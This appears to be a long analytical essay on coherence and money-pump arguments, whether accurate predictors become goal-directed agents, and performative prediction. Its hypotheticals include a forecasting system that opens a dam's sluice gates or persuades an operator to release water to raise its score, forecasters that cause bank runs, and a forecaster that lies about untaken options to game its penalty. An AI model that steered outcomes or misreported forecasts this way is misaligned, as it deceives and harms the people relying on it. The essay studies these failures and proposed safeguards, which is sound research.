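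In another example, a hospital administrator called Robert can spend $1 million on a liver transplant that saves one child, or $10,000 on hygiene training that saves about a hundred patients. If Robert pays for the transplant and turns down the training, he could have saved more lives with the same money. But this is a mistake only if he wants to save lives, and Yudkowsky says that logic alone can't prove he must want to.

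WeatherNext 2 has neither preferences nor money, though any predictor could be described as preferring low penalties. A comment under *Contra “Strong Coherence”* applies this idea to large models trained on prediction. The commenter calls such a model's utility function "perfectly shallow" because it would concern only the next output in each context. A system with this utility function would place no value on anything that happened after the output, so nobody could lead it through a series of trades to a position it liked less. The commenter expects reinforcement learning to produce narrower and sparser goals.

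A money pump works only if the victim ends up with something it likes less than what it could have had. A system with no preferences likes no outcome less than another, so no series of trades can leave it worse off by its own standards.

A pure predictor also lacks the process that would remove such losses. According to AI Impacts, a system will reform itself only if it can detect its incoherence and its likely losses are large enough to matter. It must also treat those losses as a reason to change, rather than accept them because it approved of every trade, and it must be able to alter its own preferences. A trained predictor with fixed parameters can't alter its preferences, and it may have none. Developers can retrain it, but if they use the same penalty, they will again reduce only prediction error.

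### Coherent credences without coherent choices

Penalizing prediction error does push a predictor towards coherent *credences*. A theorem by Predd and colleagues implies that training can reduce the penalty by removing an incoherence, but only if the penalty is calculated over the conflicting forecasts together.

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) gives an example in which the best possible predictor of a collection of texts can be money-pumped. Suppose half the authors assert some claim and half deny it, but 80% of the formal texts come from authors who assert it and 80% of the informal texts come from authors who deny it. The best predictor will then give the claim a probability of 80% when asked formally and 20% when asked informally. A trader could buy a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true for 20 cents and sell it back for 80 cents, making 60 cents whether or not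 the claim is true. More data would not help, because the predictor is already right about the texts and the training penalty is computed separately for each answer.

Dragonevskiy found inconsistencies of this kind in language models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. A trader could make a guaranteed profit of up to 15 cents per dollar staked by comparing a model's answers across question formats, or its answers about a claim and its negation. Training a model against a simulated trader reduced the profit available from negations about a hundredfold. In half of the first runs, the model ended up giving uninformative answers, but a penalty for poor calibration solved this without reducing accuracy on the task. Low measured incoherence could still be misleading, because the 7-billion-parameter model's low score came partly from assigning probabilities near 0 or 1 on most questions.

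This experiment uses a trader's exploitation of the model as a training signal, which makes the model's probabilities more consistent. The training doesn't require giving the model money or a reason to want it.

*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) also points out that a predictor can be accurate at every point and yet revise its forecasts incoherently. Suppose a model gives rain a probability of 50%. It gives equal probability to a high or low pressure reading tonight, and would move its rain forecast to 40% after a high reading or 80% after a low one. Its average later forecast is therefore 60%, which is 10 percentage points above its current one. The paper proves that if the gap between the two forecasts is $D$, the sure loss an opponent can impose on a bettor is at most a fraction $D/(1+D)$ of the bettor's wealth. Here that is 0.1/1.1, or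 about 9%.

The researchers also tested formulas for deciding which data to collect next. The formulas agree when a model is coherent, but they selected different data for every approximate model tested. The size of the resulting loss depended mainly on the model's accuracy. In all these cases, the loss falls on whoever uses the forecasts to bet or choose experiments, not on a model that only issues them.

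### Whether coherence excludes any behaviour

Rohin Shah questions whether coherence implies anything even for agents, arguing in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* that any behaviour maximizes some utility function. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) illustrates his point with a creature that only twitches on the ground. It maximizes expected utility if its utility function gives 1 to whatever it actually does in each situation and 0 to everything else. Leike and Hutter got a similar result for agents with finite lifetimes, but they chose the agent's credences to fit its behaviour, whereas Shah chooses its utilities. Similarly, someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home has not necessarily fallen for a money pump, since she may have wanted a few days in Paris.

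Richard Ngo argues that coherence remains badly defined for real behaviour even if we make the obvious repair and restrict what preferences can be about. If preferences concern only the state of the world at a single moment, they exclude some reasonable goals, such as writing a book that somebody reads every year for a thousand years, because the state of the world in any one year might not show whether you had succeeded. A taxi passenger who travels in a circle also never returns to exactly the same state, since she is older and remembers the rides. But if preferences can concern whole histories of the world, any series of actions is coherent.

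A commenter replied that two histories should count as the same outcome unless some process that shapes the agent could favour one over the other. No developer or selection process favours one exact order of a creature's twitches, so a utility function could no longer single out the order that occurred. Ngo, who had anticipated a reply like this, thinks that once we use human judgement to decide which differences matter, the argument depends on that judgement rather than on the mathematical theorems.

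The reply seems good enough for systems with known goals. If we know that Robert wants to save lives, we can recognize when he is wasting money. But we have to learn his goals from somewhere else, and we can't infer anything about what a pure predictor wants from its low error.

### Preferences with gaps

The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes a different part of the argument in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). Many writers on AI safety have claimed that certain theorems show that any agent that doesn't maximize expected utility is liable to give up things it values and get nothing in return. Thornley went through the theorems they cite and found that none of them shows this. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage don't concern losses. Dutch book arguments do, but they constrain credences, not preferences. Abraham Wald's complete class theorem also concerns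 avoidable losses, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

Thornley is particularly doubtful about completeness. *Why Not Subagents?* gives an example of how an agent could violate it, in which the agent prefers pepperoni to mushroom on its pizza but has no preference between anchovy and either of them. This can't be indifference in the usual sense, because anchovy would then have the same utility as both pepperoni and mushroom, which have different utilities.

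This agent has no objection to trading pepperoni for anchovy, or anchovy for mushroom, but making both trades would leave it with mushroom when it could have kept pepperoni, which it prefers. To avoid this, Thornley suggests that it never choose anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. Having given up pepperoni, it will refuse mushroom and keep the anchovy. If the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers and its own later choices, this policy never makes it act against a preference, and no pump of this kind can exploit it.

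Sami Petersen develops the idea formally in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. Under his rule, an agent chooses by comparing the whole plans that are acceptable to it. The rule is meant to keep the agent from ever accepting a sure loss or passing up a sure gain, even though some of its options remain incomparable. A commenter on the paper objected that this only "frontloads" the problem, because the agent will choose much like one with complete preferences from the first step. In the pizza case, an agent that has sworn off mushroom does behave as if it ranked anchovy higher. So Thornley and Petersen show that avoiding losses doesn't require complete preferences, but it's less clear how differently an agent without them would behave in practice.

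Shah replied to Thornley that theorems always have conditions, and that people often leave some out when they summarize a theorem in English. He agreed that completeness is one of these conditions but thought a more important one was that the AI has goals at all. Thornley agreed that anyone who uses coherence theorems to argue that AI is dangerous must also argue that the AI will be goal-directed.

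### Whether the losses are worth preventing

Even for an agent with goals, fixing circular preferences may not be worth the effort. The philosopher Adam Bales argues this in *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2025), using the example of company boards. Boards often decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. If Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, then a board made up of these three prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Companies face fierce competition, yet they have not abandoned majority voting, presumably because rivals can seldom exploit it or because it has other advantages.

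A money pump also needs someone who knows the agent's preferences, has the right goods to trade, and wants to exploit the agent. They could usually profit more easily through fraud or better information, and coherent preferences don't protect against either. Coherence is also hard to achieve, because calculating expected utilities over a detailed model of the world quickly becomes intractable. Developers could put the same effort into making the system better at finance, for example.

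Bales therefore doubts that advanced AI will be fully immune to exploitation. He still thinks considerations like Yudkowsky's may push such AI towards approximate coherence, especially in the situations it meets most often. This is a reasonable reading of the evidence from companies, which eliminate many kinds of waste but still make decisions by voting.

### How the pressure would act

Grace defends a similarly modest conclusion against Shah. She accepts that any behaviour *could* be coherent, but thinks the important question is how likely different behaviours are. She also thinks it matters whether an agent's actions fit the preferences it actually has, not whether an observer could invent preferences to fit them. She compares two parked cars. In the first, a couple are happily sitting together. In the second, one person wants to go to the mountains, their partner wants to go to the sea,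 and neither will give in. The cars look the same from outside, but the second is much more likely to drive off once the couple settle their disagreement.

She also imagines an assistant program that buys a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, then saves $1 by agreeing to go only in the evenings. Its user now pays $6 for less than the original $5 membership offered. You could invent a utility function that favours this exact sequence, but if the program's actual goal is for its user to have both a good membership and more money, it has a reason to change how it compares options.

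Grace describes three ways such pressure could act: agents may reform their own preferences, the people or selection processes that produce agents may favour more coherent ones, and coherent agents may outcompete incoherent ones. She expects the resulting agent to resemble the original, but with less internal conflict. An agent that valued a red ball at anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls would probably settle on a figure such as twelve, and would be unlikely to develop an unrelated passion. It would pursue much the same things with less waste, so it would usually look more goal-directed.

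She doesn't know how strong the pressure toward coherence is. It has not been strong enough to make humans coherent over hundreds of thousands of years. She also says coherence arguments don't obviously apply to something without anything like preferences, although its makers' preferences could have a similar effect. For example, if you refuse to pay $13 for a red ball and your AI buys you one for $15, you have a reason to change the AI whether or not it has preferences.

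Money-pump arguments give some reason to expect that a system that already has goals and resources will waste less as it improves, and so pursue its original goals more effectively. They don't show that its preferences will become complete, that all its inconsistencies will disappear, or that it will have any particular goal.

Money-pump arguments give no reason to expect coherent choices from a system without goals. It has no preferences to reform, so the first of Grace's routes does not apply. Its makers and the market can still favour better forecasts, but this affects its credences. Its makers may also decide to turn it into an agent, for reasons unrelated to money pumps.

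The arguments do apply to a larger system that combines a predictor with a goal. Suppose an electricity trading firm uses a weather model that gives inconsistent probabilities, and a rival makes money from the inconsistency. The firm has preferences, money to lose and the ability to change its software, so it has a reason to correct the probabilities or stop relying on them. This may make the weather model more coherent, but it won't give the model the goal of increasing the firm's profits.

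## Whether good prediction requires choosing what to compute and observe

A money pump can't exploit a system that never chooses, but a system may have to make choices to predict difficult things. An astronomer trying to determine a new asteroid's orbit must decide where to point the telescope tonight, and a weather service with an hour of computer time must decide which storms to simulate in detail. If hard questions can't be answered from whatever data happen to arrive, and time for thinking is limited, a near-ideal predictor has to choose well what to observe and compute. That looks like pursuing a goal. Even if that goal is only accuracy, the system could have reasons to seek computers, money and freedom from interruption.

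### What an observation is worth

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that free information never has a negative expected value for someone who will use it properly. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) describes the puzzle that prompted the proof, which came from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. A bettor can calculate a horse's chance of winning from one fact, that the champion jockey will ride it, or from that fact and many others. The puzzle is why the bettor should rely on the second calculation if both are correct. Ramsey had sketched a similar proof in an unpublished note, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931.

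The walker with the umbrella can illustrate Good's answer. With a 60% chance of rain, she expected 5 from taking the umbrella and 4 from leaving it (10 if it stayed dry, 0 if it rained). Suppose she can first consult a barometer that is right 80% of the time, whether or not rain is coming. The table multiplies the probability of each reading by the expected utility of each act after that reading:

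| Reading | Probability | Take the umbrella | Leave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.56 | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| Dry | 0.44 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Total | 1.00 | 5.0 | 4.0 |

Without the barometer, she has to pick one column, and the better total is 5. With it, she can pick the better entry in each row, for a total of 2.8 + 3.2 = 6. The reading is therefore worth 1 to her. If $g(k,j)$ is the entry for reading $k$ and act $j$, Good's theorem is the inequality

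$$\sum_k \max_j g(k,j)\;\ge\;\max_j \sum_k g(k,j)$$

The left side can't be smaller than the right, because someone who has seen the reading can still choose the same act in every row. The two sides are equal only if one act is best for every reading. A barometer that was right 55% of the time wouldn't help this walker, since she would take the umbrella either way.

The weak barometer would still be useful to a forecaster who cared only about accuracy, because it lowers the expected Brier penalty for a rain forecast from 0.24 to about 0.238. The better barometer lowers it to about 0.156. Pruss (2026) notes in *More on strong open-mindedness* that no proper scoring rule requires a forecaster to refuse free information.

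Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* sets out the conditions of Good's proof. The observation must not change the thing observed, as it does in an Abbott and Costello film when Costello, who has to keep a match dry, lights it to make sure that it is. The chooser must also be certain that she will update by conditioning and then pick the best act.

Even then, some decision theories allow exceptions. In Newcomb's problem, a transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a fairly reliable test predicted that you would take only the opaque one. Someone who treats her own choice as evidence about the contents will take only the opaque box. If she could look inside first, she would take both boxes whatever she saw. But people who take both usually find the opaque box empty, so she would rather not look. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz rejects as plainly false the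 unrestricted claim that informed decisions are always at least as good as uninformed ones.

The most important condition for a predictor is that the information takes no time or money to get. Observations usually take both, so a system that chooses among them has to weigh accuracy against other things.

### Computations as actions

The same reasoning applies to thinking. According to *Selecting Computations* (2014), James Matheson pointed out in 1968 that deciding what to compute is itself a decision problem. Around 1990, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald formulated this problem as a series of decisions and used that formulation to control the search in an Othello program.

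*Learning to select computations* (2017) formalizes the choice of what to compute as a decision problem. The states are the system's beliefs, the actions are computations that change those beliefs, and each computation carries a penalty. Russell and Wefald's *value of computation* is the expected improvement in the final decision if the system performs a computation now and continues optimally, minus the penalties for all the computations involved. When no computation has a positive value, the system should stop thinking and act.

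For example, suppose a program has to state the probability that some remote digit of π is even. If it answers 50% immediately, its Brier penalty will be 0.25. Calculating the digit would reduce that penalty to zero, but it takes two stages, each of which adds 0.05 to the program's total penalty. The first stage reveals nothing about the digit by itself, but it is worth 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15 because it makes the second stage possible. A program that evaluated only one stage at a time would guess, because the first stage adds to the penalty without improving the prediction. If each stage added 0.15, guessing would be better, because the two stages would add 0.30.

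So even a question about arithmetic can call for a plan that gives up something now for a benefit later. A logical inductor avoids such choices only because it has no deadline. But this plan concerns only the program's own reasoning, and no choice of computation can change the digit. A system could be very good at this kind of planning without having any preferences about the outside world.

### Gwern's case for agents

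The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that systems which only answer questions will lose to systems that act. The economic part of the argument is that firms will want to remove human supervisors because they slow decisions down. If a supervisor accounts for half the delay in each of a trading program's decisions, improving the program can at most double the speed of the whole process. Gwern also argues that agents should be better at *inference*, which matters more for prediction.

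Gwern counts many things as actions. A neural network can choose which parts of an input to concentrate on and how long to keep computing. A learning system can choose which examples to train on next, request new ones, adjust its own design, or run experiments in the world.

Choosing which data to collect can greatly reduce how much you need. Suppose a substance melts somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, and each test shows whether it has melted at one temperature. Ten tests locate the melting point to within a degree if you always test the middle of the remaining range, while testing at random temperatures takes something like a thousand. Gwern cites a general result of this kind from a 2010 survey by Burr Settles, in which choosing the examples on a toy problem reduces the number needed for an error of $\varepsilon$ from the order of $1/\varepsilon$ to the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

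Passive data can also have gaps that more of the same data won't fill. Experts avoid the most catastrophic mistakes, so records of their work contain little about what happens after such a mistake. A collection of random robot-arm movements may not include a single successful grip. Gwern cites the Go program AlphaGo as an example of escaping such limits. It reached professional level by predicting human moves and became superhuman by playing against itself.

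Gwern also offers a "trivial proof" that an agent can do at least as well as any tool. The agent can always decline to act, so it can match the tool where actions don't help and beat it where they do. Gwern adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when to stop acting, and must look far enough ahead to benefit from exploration. As in Good's theorem, extra options can't hurt an agent that uses them perfectly, but the proof doesn't show how much they help or that a particular system will learn to use them well.

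The argument defines "action" too broadly to show much about goals. Its best evidence comes from the mildest kinds of action. Attention mechanisms, which let a network give some parts of its input more weight than others, greatly improved machine translation, but giving weight to a word is not a step towards acquiring power. The procedure for finding a melting point would fit in a few lines of code. AlphaGo was much more active, but self-play trained it to win, not to predict what people would play. WeatherNext 2 forecasts extremely well from records that people chose to collect.

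Gwern would reply that there is no sharp boundary between an algorithm and its environment, only layers, and that a system can do more if it controls more of them. That seems right, and a company that wanted the most accurate system possible would have some reason to let it choose experiments as well as computations.

### Whether a goal of accuracy spreads

Suppose a system has to estimate the probability that a reservoir will fall below a certain level by October. It can make twenty lookups in a database of rainfall records, water bills and dam inspections before it answers.

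People could write the rule for choosing lookups. Their code might use a predictor to estimate how much each lookup is likely to reduce its uncertainty, run the best one, add the result to the predictor's input, and repeat. Training never adjusts this rule, so it can't give the rule an aim that nobody wrote into it. The rule could still do damage if the people who wrote it were careless about the options. If these included opening the dam's sluice gates, the code might select that, because the level of an empty reservoir is easy to predict. Gwern mentions a similar concern from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that a question-answering system could make its questions easier by simplifying or controlling the world.

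Alternatively, developers could train a network to choose the lookups and reward it when the final forecast is accurate. If every training question is about a past year and the lookups only retrieve stored records, the network cannot change the answers, so it can raise its score only by finding better evidence. But if it trains on questions that are not yet settled and can send email, a message that persuades the dam's operator to release water might also raise its score, and training would then favour sending such messages.

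The period over which developers add up the rewards matters too. A network rewarded for its total accuracy over a year gains in training from having more computers next month, while a network rewarded separately for each question does not. The standard worry about lasting goals applies in full to the network rewarded over a year, and Bengio and colleagues consider it a serious objection to their own proposal.

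Training on past questions leaves some doubt about what a network has learned. On questions about last year's reservoir levels, a network that learned to look for evidence would behave identically to one that learned to do whatever makes its forecast come out right. They would differ only once they had access to the reservoir gates.

A third kind of system is rewarded for keeping the town supplied with water, so accuracy is useful to it only as a means to that end. Like the walker with the weak barometer, it has no use for information that wouldn't change what it does, so it might remain a poor forecaster of anything irrelevant to that task. It also has a direct reason to take control of the gates, and perhaps to issue alarming forecasts so that people use less water.

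The search procedure, the accuracy-trained network and the water-supply agent all choose what to observe. They differ in whether their choices can affect the thing being scored and whether they benefit from influence that lasts beyond the current question. These two properties seem to be better warning signs of goal pursuit than the ability to choose what to observe.

*Tools want to become agents* makes a related argument about tools that find plans. If you ask such a tool for the best way to achieve something with the resources you have, the tool is one of those resources, and possibly the most powerful, so the best plan may be to let it act as an agent. This is a good reason to be careful with requests for plans, but the goal comes from the request, and a request for a prediction, such as how likely the reservoir is to run low, doesn't supply one.

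Bengio and colleagues respond to the claim that a good predictor must actively gather information by separating the part of a system that acts from the part that predicts. In their "Scientist AI" design, explicit code or human beings decide what to look up. They would allow a search or simulation only if it reduces error on the current question, and its result may reach the predictor only as evidence. If developers do train a component to choose searches, they should judge it only by whether it improves the predictor's training objective, which measures how far the predictor is from the probabilities that a fixed dataset supports. Opening the sluice gates would not change that dataset. The predictor can still help choose searches, because its data include records of earlier ones, from which it can learn to forecast what a new search would find.

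This answers the claim that the *predictor* must have goals. The system as a whole still gathers information to be accurate, but its aim is written down where people can inspect it. It's less clear that such a system could compete with one that learned to experiment by trial and error, since hand-written rules may miss useful experiments. Bengio and colleagues leave the design of a tool-using version to later work. They also warn that training the predictor itself on live interactions and their results would bring back the pressure they want to exclude.

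### What a competent agent has to know

It is easier to show that pursuing goals competently requires good prediction than to show the reverse. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues prove that an agent competent at enough multi-step goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its surroundings.

Their theorem covers environments with a finite number of states, in which the agent has at least two actions and always sees the current state. It must be possible to get from any state to any other, and the probability $p$ that a given action leads from one given state to another must not change over time. The goals are sequences of up to $n$ steps, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, and either-or combinations of such sequences. For each goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best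 achievable chance. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about whether the agent's preferences are coherent. For $n$ greater than 1, they show that one can calculate an estimate $\hat p$ of each such probability from the agent's policy alone, and that its error is limited by

$$|\hat p-p|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(1-\delta)(n-1)}}$$

If the true probability is 0.3 and $\delta$ is 0.1, the estimate is within about 0.07 for goals of 101 steps and within about 0.007 for goals of 10,001 steps.

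One can extract the model by giving the agent a series of either-or goals and observing which half it pursues. For example, a robot might face a sticky door that opens on 30% of pushes. It must commit to either "at most $r$ openings in ten pushes" or "more than $r$", and it succeeds if the outcome it chose happens. When $r$ is 2, "more than 2" has a 62% chance, so a competent robot chooses it. When $r$ is 3, "at most 3" has a 65% chance, so the robot switches. The switch indicates that the door opens about three times in ten, and longer series of pushes would give a more precise estimate. A less competent robot may switch a little early or late, which makes the estimate rougher.

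Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption. The method still recovered the probabilities with low average error, and the error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

Agents that care only about the next state are an exception. Such an agent needs to know which of two buttons is more likely to open a door, but not how likely either is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal agent of this kind need not contain a model that anyone could extract from its policy. For other agents, the theorem shows that the policy contains the information needed for a model, but it doesn't show that the agent uses that information to plan. The model may also leave out rare events.

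None of this implies that a predictor has goals. The theorem starts with an agent that competently pursues the goals it is given, and recovers a model from those goals and the agent's behaviour. Planning derives behaviour from a model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from a model and behaviour. The model alone is not enough for either. For example, knowing that the door opens on 30% of pushes is equally useful to a robot trying to open it and to one trying to keep it shut.

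However, a good model makes an agent much easier to build. As Richens and colleagues point out, the builder can use the model to find a good policy for any well-defined objective without further contact with the environment. Sometimes even this planning is unnecessary. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) treats predicting an action's result and predicting the next action as two questions about the same joint distribution of actions and observations. A predictor trained on records of what people saw and did can learn to do both, and connecting its predicted actions to a machine that carries them out produces an agent.

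## When a forecast changes what it forecasts

A forecast can affect events simply because people read it. If a trusted source announces that a bank is likely to suffer a run, depositors may hurry to withdraw their money and so cause the run. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call predictions *performative* when they influence the outcome being predicted. In one of their examples, a lender expects a borrower to default and therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

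Suppose an AI system publishes the probability that a bank will suffer a run this month. If the figure is below 60%, most depositors stay calm and the chance of a run is 30%. If it is 60% or more, they panic and the chance is 95%. A forecast of 50% would be wrong, because the chance of a run would then be 30%. Only 30% and 95% are *self-consistent*, meaning they are still correct after depositors read them.

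Both forecasts are honest, but the second scores better. When a forecast matches the true probability $p$, its expected Brier penalty is $p(1-p)$. That is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for the first forecast and 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 for the second, because a nearly certain event is easier to predict. So if developers select the system for accuracy measured after its forecasts are published, they push it towards causing the run. Checking its track record would not reveal the problem. *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction* (King and Mertens, 2023) defines a self-fulfilling prophecy, roughly, as a prediction that brings about its own truth, and notes that true predictions are hard to fault.

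The score can also favour a false forecast. In a version of Perdomo and colleagues' biased coin example, the chance of heads is 70% plus one fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. Only a forecast of 75% matches the chance it produces, and its expected penalty is 0.1875. Announcing 83% raises the actual chance only to about 77%, but the expected penalty falls to about 0.183 because the coin becomes more predictable, which lowers the penalty by more than the exaggeration raises it.

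Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that if events respond smoothly to forecasts, and in a sufficiently varied way, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent unless it assigns some outcome a probability of 0 or 1. Proper scoring rules guarantee honesty only when the forecast can't affect the event.

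People may help a prediction come true even when the system behind it learns nothing. In an experiment in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), participants chose between taking one box and taking two, five times in a row, and found out after each round what an AI had predicted. The AI made the same prediction every time. When it predicted that people would take both boxes, more of them did so as the rounds went on, and its accuracy rose. Its accuracy did not rise when it predicted one box. Someone who saw only the accuracy figures might have thought the AI was improving.

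### What the training rewards

Training a system on a fixed record of past bank runs gives it no incentive to steer events, because its forecasts cannot change the record, just as the reservoir network could not change the answers to questions about past years. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) makes this point about language models trained on historical text, but adds that their behaviour once their predictions do have effects depends on how they generalize. The record may well contain evidence that alarming forecasts cause runs. A model that had learned this, and had learned that people would read its answer, might still forecast as if its answer had no effect, or it might look for a forecast that would remain accurate after people reacted to it. Its training would not have determined which it did, or whether it would give 30% or 95%.

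Abram Demski informally stated the worry about self-fulfilling forecasts in the story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*. In a reply, *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, John_Maxwell (2019) suggested that such a machine might not identify itself in its own model of the world, even if the model included a thing called the Predict-O-Matic that seems to make accurate predictions.

Often, though, developers retrain a system on data that its earlier forecasts have influenced. If the first model gives every bank a 20% chance of a run, 30% of the banks suffer one, so the second model and all later ones predict 30%. If the first model predicts 70%, 95% of the banks suffer a run, and the later models predict 95%. The first forecast determines which rate the later models settle on, and Oesterheld and colleagues observe the same dependence on the starting point in retraining generally. Each round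 of training takes the latest results as given and fits the model to them. Retraining can therefore lock in a high rate of bank runs, but it doesn't favour that rate for being predictable.

Retraining doesn't always lead to a stable forecast. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, describe officials who impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a large Covid outbreak exceeds 50%. If distancing always works and an outbreak always follows without it, every forecast is wrong, and retraining makes the forecast alternate between 0% and 100% forever. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if outcomes respond mildly enough to the model and the penalty is smooth and curves steeply enough. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the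 result to any online learning method whose average penalty ends up no worse than that of the best fixed model in hindsight.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that retraining can converge even when the model's influence is strong, provided that developers also penalize large predictions. His example is a platform that predicts how long people will watch a video and gives more prominence to videos with high predictions. If $s$ is the part of the watching time that depends on the video's quality, $\beta$ is the strength of the platform's influence and $\delta$ is the strength of the extra penalty, each round of retraining turns the prediction $f_t$ into

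$$f_{t+1}=\frac{s+\beta f_t}{1+\delta}$$

Let $s$ be 10 minutes and $\beta$ be 1.5. Without the extra penalty, predictions that start at 0 go to 10, 25 and 47.5 minutes and keep growing. With $\delta=1$, they settle at 20 minutes. But people then watch for 10 + 1.5 × 20 = 40 minutes, so the prediction is half the true figure. If $\beta$ is the same for every video, these inaccurate predictions still rank the videos by quality, which may be all the platform needs.

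When developers reward accuracy after deployment, they favor forecasters that steer outcomes. If they release several versions of the bank forecaster and keep those with the best published records, a version that always outputs 95% will beat one that always outputs 30%. Neither version needs to represent a goal, or even banks, since each could consist of a single stored number.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, demonstrated this with a predictor that consists of two learned numbers. It has to predict two random quantities that both average zero, so the best predictions are 0 and 0 if it doesn't influence the outcome. But if its prediction for the second quantity exceeds 0.5, the first quantity stops varying on the next step. Such a prediction adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error on the second quantity but removes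 all the later variation in the first. With ordinary gradient descent, the predictor learned to predict 0 and 0. Krueger and colleagues then trained several copies side by side and, at regular intervals, replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. This often produced predictors that predicted above 0.5 for the second quantity and so stopped the first from varying, although performance was still measured by prediction error.

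So a system can acquire a tendency to steer without having a goal. The researchers warn that a seemingly harmless change to the training method could introduce this tendency. They also tried moving the copies between environments so that no copy benefited from its own earlier influence. This worked in the simple tests but not in a simulation of content recommendation.

Selection can only favour steering that some version of a system already happens to do. A system with a represented goal could also steer in situations it had never met, by working out the effects of each possible forecast and picking the one with the best expected score. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists this kind of search as one route to steering, alongside selection by competition and unexpected generalization from historical data.

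### Scoring only the forecasts nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a *counterfactual oracle*, a question-answering system that earns a score only when nobody sees its answer. Occasionally, a random event $E$ hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic process waits for the outcome and scores the answer. Otherwise, the system gets zero and shuts down before anyone reads the answer. Its best answer to a question about a quantity $F$ is therefore $\mathbb{E}(F\mid E)$, the expected value of $F$ when the answer is hidden, and nothing the system writes can affect that value.

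The drawback is that its forecasts are of what would happen if nobody read them. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When people see a prediction, the company's profit becomes 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the prediction. The network learned to predict almost perfectly what profits would be if nobody saw its predictions, but the predictions it published stayed wrong. For a company that would have made 6, it predicts 6, and the company makes 7.8. A prediction of 10.5 would have come true.

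The scheme also has practical drawbacks. The system learns only from hidden answers, so people have to go without some of the forecasts they asked for. They also can't ask a second oracle a question whose answer was hidden, because the first would then be predicting a world influenced by the second one's answer.

People who want a warning often want to know what would happen if nobody read the forecast. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) observes that someone who asks about future risks hopes for predictions that prevent themselves from coming true. In its oracle design, answers go unread only in the model the system uses for planning, so no real answer has to be withheld from people. The design therefore depends on how well that model represents a world without the answer.

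### Changing the score

Another approach lets people read the forecasts but changes how the forecasts are scored. For a yes-or-no event, Oesterheld and colleagues found scoring rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close as one likes to a self-consistent one. As the permitted error shrinks, however, accuracy at some probabilities has to matter exponentially more than accuracy at others. A model trained this way might, for example, learn to forecast much less accurately near 50% than near 67%. If there are several self-consistent forecasts, such a rule still favours either the highest or the lowest. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can eliminate the error.

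Boeken and colleagues suggest asking what will happen given each possible response. In the Covid example, the forecaster would say that there will be an outbreak without distancing and none with it, and both statements are true regardless of what the officials read.

But a forecaster can then gain by lying about the option nobody takes. With the numbers from one of their examples, a regulator might want to save a bank that has a 50% chance of surviving with an emergency loan and a 25% chance without one. If the forecaster reports both chances honestly, the regulator makes the loan, and the forecaster's expected Brier penalty is 0.25. If it claims that the bank has only a 20% chance with the loan, the regulator withholds the loan. The forecaster is then scored on its accurate 25% forecast, its expected penalty is only 0.1875, and nobody tests the false claim.

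Their remedy is to penalize only the gap between the forecast and the probability that results from it. In the original example, forecasts of 30% and 95% both have a gap of zero, so the forecaster no longer has a reason to prefer a run. It has no reason to avoid one either. The difficulty is that nobody observes the true probability. If $n$ comparable cases receive the forecast $f$ and the event happens in a share $\hat p$ of them, one can estimate the squared gap by

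$$(\hat p-f)^2-\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n-1}$$

On average, the second term removes the part of the difference due to chance. The formula needs at least two cases for each condition, but a single bank in a single crisis provides only one.

Hudson uses competition instead. Two predictors each receive their own score minus the other's, so if one makes the outcome easier to predict, both scores improve and the gain cancels. Suppose one predictor tells the lie about the loan and the other is honest. The regulator acts on the more optimistic forecast and makes the loan. The liar's expected penalty is now 0.34 and the honest predictor's is 0.25, so lying lowers the liar's expected net score by 0.09. Hudson proves that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes and predictors alike, only zero-sum rules like this one can secure both honest forecasts and the user's preferred action.

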